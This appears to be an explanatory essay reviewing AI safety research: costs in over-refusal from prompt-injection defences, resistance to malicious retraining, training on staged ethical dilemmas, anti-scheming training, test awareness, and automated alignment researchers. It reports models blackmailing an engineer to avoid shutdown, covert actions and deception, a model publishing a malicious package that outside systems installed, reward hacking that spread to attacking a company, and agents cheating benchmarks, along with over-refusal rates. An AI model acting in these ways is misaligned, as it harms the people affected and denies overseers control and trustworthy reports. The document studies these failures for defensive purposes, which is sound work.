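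The exception, Gemma 3, is more informative because it kept most of its abilities. With 30 examples, full retraining raised its refusal of lookalikes from 2.8% to 18.4%. With 120 examples, the rate was 46.4%, and the share of ordinary requests it answered fell from 96.4% to 70.0%. More training data made over-refusal worse, even though half of the added examples were harmless. Average over-refusal rose with every defence in the table except DDPO, where it fell from 12.2% to 9.3%.

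Focusing on over-refusal of lookalikes can also obscure a larger loss of helpful answers to ordinary requests. With 30 examples, AttentionSwitch raised the refusal rate on lookalikes by about 1.4 percentage points and lowered the share of ordinary requests that got a helpful answer by about the same amount. If 1 in 100 harmless requests is a lookalike, then for every million harmless requests, the defence would cause about 140 more refusals of lookalikes and leave about 14,000 more ordinary requests without a helpful answer.

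Developers can limit the damage in several ways. Obidov and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used training responses close to what the model already wrote, so that training changed little else. Letting the defence depend on the prompt also helped. When Obidov and colleagues replaced their prompt-dependent factors with fixed ones, the defence rejected only 82.9% of attacks and refused slightly more lookalikes. Developers can also add lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data. In the invented example of the model that refused all role-play, adding harmless role-play would have blocked the shortcut.

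Safety training does not always make models refuse harmless requests or lose general ability. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers. However, a leaderboard score is a broad measure and might not reveal whether a model tends to ignore legitimate instructions in a document.

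### Resistance to malicious retraining

When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain it. Earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that ten harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. The 2026 paper proposes a method called Patcher, which exposes a model to simulated versions of this attack:

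1. Starting from the current model, the program trains a copy on harmful answers for a few hundred steps.
2. It records the total change in the copy's parameters, written δ.
3. It trains the original model to give safe answers both as it is and with δ added to its parameters.
4. It reuses the same δ for up to 1,000 training steps, then simulates a new attack.

With θ for the parameters and L for the loss on safe answers, the third step minimises

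$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta)$$

This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model instead of its input. Reusing δ avoids simulating a new attack for every training step, which would take far too much computation.

Longer simulated attacks helped up to a point. With 50 steps, the defence was weak. It improved quickly as the researchers raised the number to 300, after which further steps brought less and less. They offer a theorem to explain why longer simulations help. If the simulated attack has T₁ steps and the real one has T₂, with T₁ no larger than T₂, the relative error in the direction of each defensive training step is at most about

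$$\eta\,\bigl(a\,T_2+b\,(T_2-T_1)\bigr)$$

where η is the size of a step and a and b are constants. The real attacks in the standard test ran for 2,000 steps. Raising T₁ from 50 to 300 reduces the second term from 1,950b to 1,700b, so the whole bound falls by at most 13%. That does not account for such a large improvement, and the bound also keeps falling until T₁ reaches 2,000, well past the point where the gains flattened. The researchers suggest that the gains flatten because the attacker's data differ from the data in the simulation, which the theorem assumes away.

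Their results with different harmful data fit that explanation. The table shows how often a small model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers after malicious retraining, averaged over three sets of test questions. The comparison model was trained on the same safe answers for the same number of steps, but without simulated attacks.

| Harmful data used by the attacker | Ordinary safety training | Patcher |
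|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the simulated attacks | 51% | 21% |
| Second collection | 56% | 35% |
| Third collection | 57% | 48% |

Patcher helped with all three collections, but much less with the third than with the familiar one. The measured benefit also depends on the judge. The table's figures come from one language model, the main judge. When four other language models judged the answers for the familiar collection, the reduction in harmful answers was only about a quarter, for example from 21.6% to 16.9%. A person who labelled 650 answers counted 137 as harmful and the main judge counted 139, which supports the main judge's overall rate. But the two often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the true reduction is uncertain.

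Attackers who know about the defence can also change how they retrain the model. Some changes raised the share of harmful answers above 40%, in one case above 60%. The researchers propose simulating more varied attacks, an approach the coverage view supports.

One result suggests that training on one kind of attack can help protect against another. Patcher's simulated attacks change only the model's parameters, but the trained model also resisted jailbreaks better. Three jailbreak methods succeeded 53.5%, 12.0% and 95.5% of the time after ordinary safety training, and 15.0%, 1.5% and 53.5% after Patcher. The paper's tests of usefulness cover maths, general knowledge and following instructions, so they might not show whether some of this improvement came from the model refusing harmless requests too.

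### Model size and thinking time

Larger models are not clearly easier to protect. With Patcher, harmful answers after malicious retraining averaged 21% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 28% for a 4-billion one and 46% for an 8-billion one. But these models differ in more than size. The two smaller ones are successive generations of one family, while the largest comes from another family and was also the easiest to corrupt after ordinary safety training, at 77%. Compared with that training, Patcher lowered the rate by 26 to 31 points in all three.

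By contrast, the defence tested by Obidov and colleagues if anything worked better against jailbreaks on larger models. Under adaptive attacks, it rejected 91% and 93% of prompts on the two largest models (13 and 27 billion parameters) and between 72% and 88% on the three smaller ones. These models also differ in design and earlier training, so size may not be the cause.

Greater general ability is not enough to protect a model either. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and resistance to hidden instructions did not improve as the models' other abilities did. Sometimes it got worse, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

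Giving a model time to reason before it answers may help more. A model that works through a task step by step may detect that the user never asked it to send a passport number. Shi and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that such reasoning improves robustness in some settings, but did not measure how much it would help Gemini against adaptive attacks.

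## Does training on staged ethical dilemmas improve conduct elsewhere?

Language models can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. An obvious response is to train a model on honeypot scenarios like these until it stops misbehaving in them. This training is useful mainly if the model also behaves well in situations that look different.

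*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried training on staged ethical dilemmas and what worked better. Anthropic tested its own models with its own evaluations, and the researchers say other laboratories need to replicate the results.

### Ten thousand declined opportunities

The main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three honeypot tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

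For training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to act unethically, totaling 30 million tokens (words or word fragments). Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its misconduct in the tests from 22% to 15%.

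This gain is small, given that every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test. Even someone who expects training to help only in similar situations would have predicted a larger gain.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. Claude wrote these with an extra instruction in its prompt, for example to oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without being told to. These responses discussed the model's values more, and training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. Increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the amount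 of data does not explain the difference between sets.

One plausible reason is that the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a response. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. If only 30 of those express the decision to decline, the model is mostly trained to imitate the other 99% of the text. A response with 600 tokens on why sabotage would be wrong gives the model much more text about values to learn from.

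However, the better responses did more than give reasons. In one published example, the model calls the change it is considering a falsification of records, criticises the unfair measure that tempted it, and plans to object through proper channels. In an example from the first set, the model also declines sabotage and mentions its integrity, but spends most of the response on the practical stakes. So some of the improvement may come from showing the model a legitimate alternative.

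### Advice for people facing dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked less like the tests. In their "difficult advice" data, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The model declines to name a threshold. It suggests letting the defences take easily reversible steps by themselves, speeding up human approval for the rest, and leaving the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

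Training on three million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million honeypot tokens. The table shows misconduct in the honeypot tests after training Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Declined honeypots, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declined honeypots with values explained, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
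| Declined honeypots with values explained, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on honeypots brought no similar improvement in such audits. These results are the strongest evidence in the study that the advice data taught something more general.

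The last two rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Anthropic produced the advice data roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and invents scenarios that test its principles.
2. Claude writes a user's question for each scenario, then rewrites it to sound more natural.
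3. Claude drafts an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out the rewriting of the question made no clear difference, but without the last step misconduct rose to 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. The advice format therefore achieved very little by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered far more. It's unclear why the last step was so important here, since an added instruction had been enough to make the honeypot data work well.

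The advice data are also less independent of the tests than they look. The researchers began by telling Claude which behaviour worried them, taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for principles relevant to it. The conversations therefore target the same fault as the honeypots, though in a different form. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many datasets on the honeypot tests, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate a dataset's true performance somewhat. The broader assessment is less prone to this problem.

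### Stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it apparently fell back on what it had learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

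If that is right, changing the general text should help. Training a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them written to resemble the honeypots, significantly reduced misconduct. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But a model that blackmails someone in 19% of tests is still far from safe, and the researchers don't know which features of the stories matter.

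The study also added tools to training environments that had been simple chats, most of which contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. The system prompts also became longer and more varied. Models trained on a mixture that included these environments improved faster on the honeypot tests. The study's summary calls the effect substantial, while the detailed account calls it "small but significant". Since the system prompts changed too, the tools may account for only part of the effect.

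Irrelevant tools help, possibly because a model whose safety training never includes tools can learn to be careful only when it has none. Adding tools to some harmful requests makes that rule fail. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* also recommends varying details that shouldn't affect the decision.

### Narrow faults and symptoms of wider ones

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. But they regard blackmail in the honeypot tests as a symptom of a much broader failure, so training on similar scenarios may remove the blackmail without fixing its cause. Developers could then no longer use the test to detect the broader failure, as the narrow-fix argument predicts.

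Training on staged dilemmas may have improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's conduct mainly in similar situations. Anthropic trained the model on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of training data mattered.

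Developers often won't know in advance whether a fault is narrow, so they need tests kept out of training to find out.

### Training against scheming

A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when studying scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

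The researchers trained two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the models to report violations and to refuse if they cannot comply. As in the Anthropic study, the aim was to teach reasons that would also apply in new situations.

The test scenarios, more than 180 environments in 26 evaluations, were unlike the training scenarios. Different researchers had built them independently, using different methods. Training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained. In conversations resembling ordinary use, where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so this reduction is not directly comparable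 with the other two.

The trained models were also more aware that they were being tested. To find out whether this awareness affected their behavior, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Awareness also increased during ordinary reinforcement learning meant to improve abilities, so training against scheming is not its only source.

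A simple calculation shows how awareness can distort the results. Let a be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises as tests, m with the subscript T its rate of misconduct in those, and m with the subscript U its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,m_T + (1-a)\,m_U$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 35% of the test scenarios, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 13%. If it recognises 98%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, even though the model still misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test.

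These figures reproduce the fall for o3, but for awareness alone to explain it in this simple model, the share of scenarios that o3 did not recognise would have to shrink by about 97%. OpenAI says only that awareness could account for some of the reduction, which seems more reasonable. Awareness could also help explain why deception fell less in the more ordinary conversations.

Training might also teach a model to hide its misconduct better. Adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place when the training attacks do not trigger it. OpenAI's researchers looked for concealment by reading the models' reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning reflects what drives the models' actions.

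### Removing the honeypots from training

Anthropic had similar concerns about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said during evaluations that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed the parts of training that it suspected of making this worse. It never trained Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, and instead used requests from users facing ethical problems.

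An early version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it was being tested, but the rate rose during training until the two were about the same. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts led it to consider testing as a possible motive. Avoiding honeypots is therefore not enough to prevent test awareness, and training a model to reason carefully about difficult requests may encourage it.

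Anthropic also tried to directly suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed when it was told it was being evaluated and when it was told it was not, then weakened that difference while the model took other tests. Misconduct did not change in the research-sabotage and framing tests, and it rose slightly in the blackmail test with some versions of the method. It rose modestly in broader audits, but weakening randomly chosen features had a similar, smaller effect, so part of the increase probably came from disturbing the model rather than from suppressing its awareness.

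This is moderately good evidence that Opus 4.5's good behaviour did not depend solely on recognising the tests. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the model's awareness of being tested the researchers suppressed. Similar experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had produced a moderate increase in misconduct, though the methods were not identical. Anthropic no longer relies on the three honeypot tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk, because these tests make models especially likely to say they are being tested.

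The problem has continued in later models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic found the model voiced awareness of being tested more often than other recent models did, although one set of audits suggested the opposite.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do real damage. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

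In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the results from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about the results of only 1% of its actions.

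The mistaken conclusion only partly explains the model's actions. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the model was reckless.

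In the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted.

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. It suggests that models may tend to assume a simulation when uncertain because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds, correct in those cases, that a website or program was simulated. The behaviour became less common over the course of training, which is evidence against training having consistently rewarded it.

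The clearest link to training involves environments that Anthropic built but left out of the training of the final version of Mythos 5. In these environments, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It dropped them partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake and says that the omission "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual degree of misalignment.

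A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. Another model then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios kept out of training. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version trained with the broader set. The exact difference is uncertain because there were so few scenarios and a model did the scoring.

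Training can also spread bad conduct to new situations. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved honestly, this version attacked an outside company's systems in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Impossible tasks can therefore teach a model to respect limits or to get around them, depending on what the developers reward.

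### Automated searches for repairs

Developers may soon leave much of this work to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that repair ten kinds of failure in small language models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

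Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, and trained the model for about half an hour per attempt. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the questions. An attempt was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is

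$$\sqrt[3]{0.8\times0.8\times0.1}=0.4$$

If an agent closes none of the gap on the third benchmark, its result is zero, however well it does on the others. It therefore cannot do well by adapting the model to just one benchmark.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues had also set aside a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it every time. They then used the held-out benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations of up to five turns.

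When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the repairs did not generalise. This fits the view that exposure has to be varied, although the variety here was in the tests that guided the search, not necessarily in the training examples.

Some agents tried the shortcut that the benchmarks were meant to prevent. Monitoring identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in ten of those the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these ten ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. But the monitor might have missed better-hidden cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that optimised harder for its score could manipulate the evaluation.

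The repairs also have to last through later training. Chen and colleagues did not test this with extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of developing a large model. In an early trial on such a model, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to repair all ten failures together in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the trial is weaker evidence about new situations than the held-out benchmarks are.
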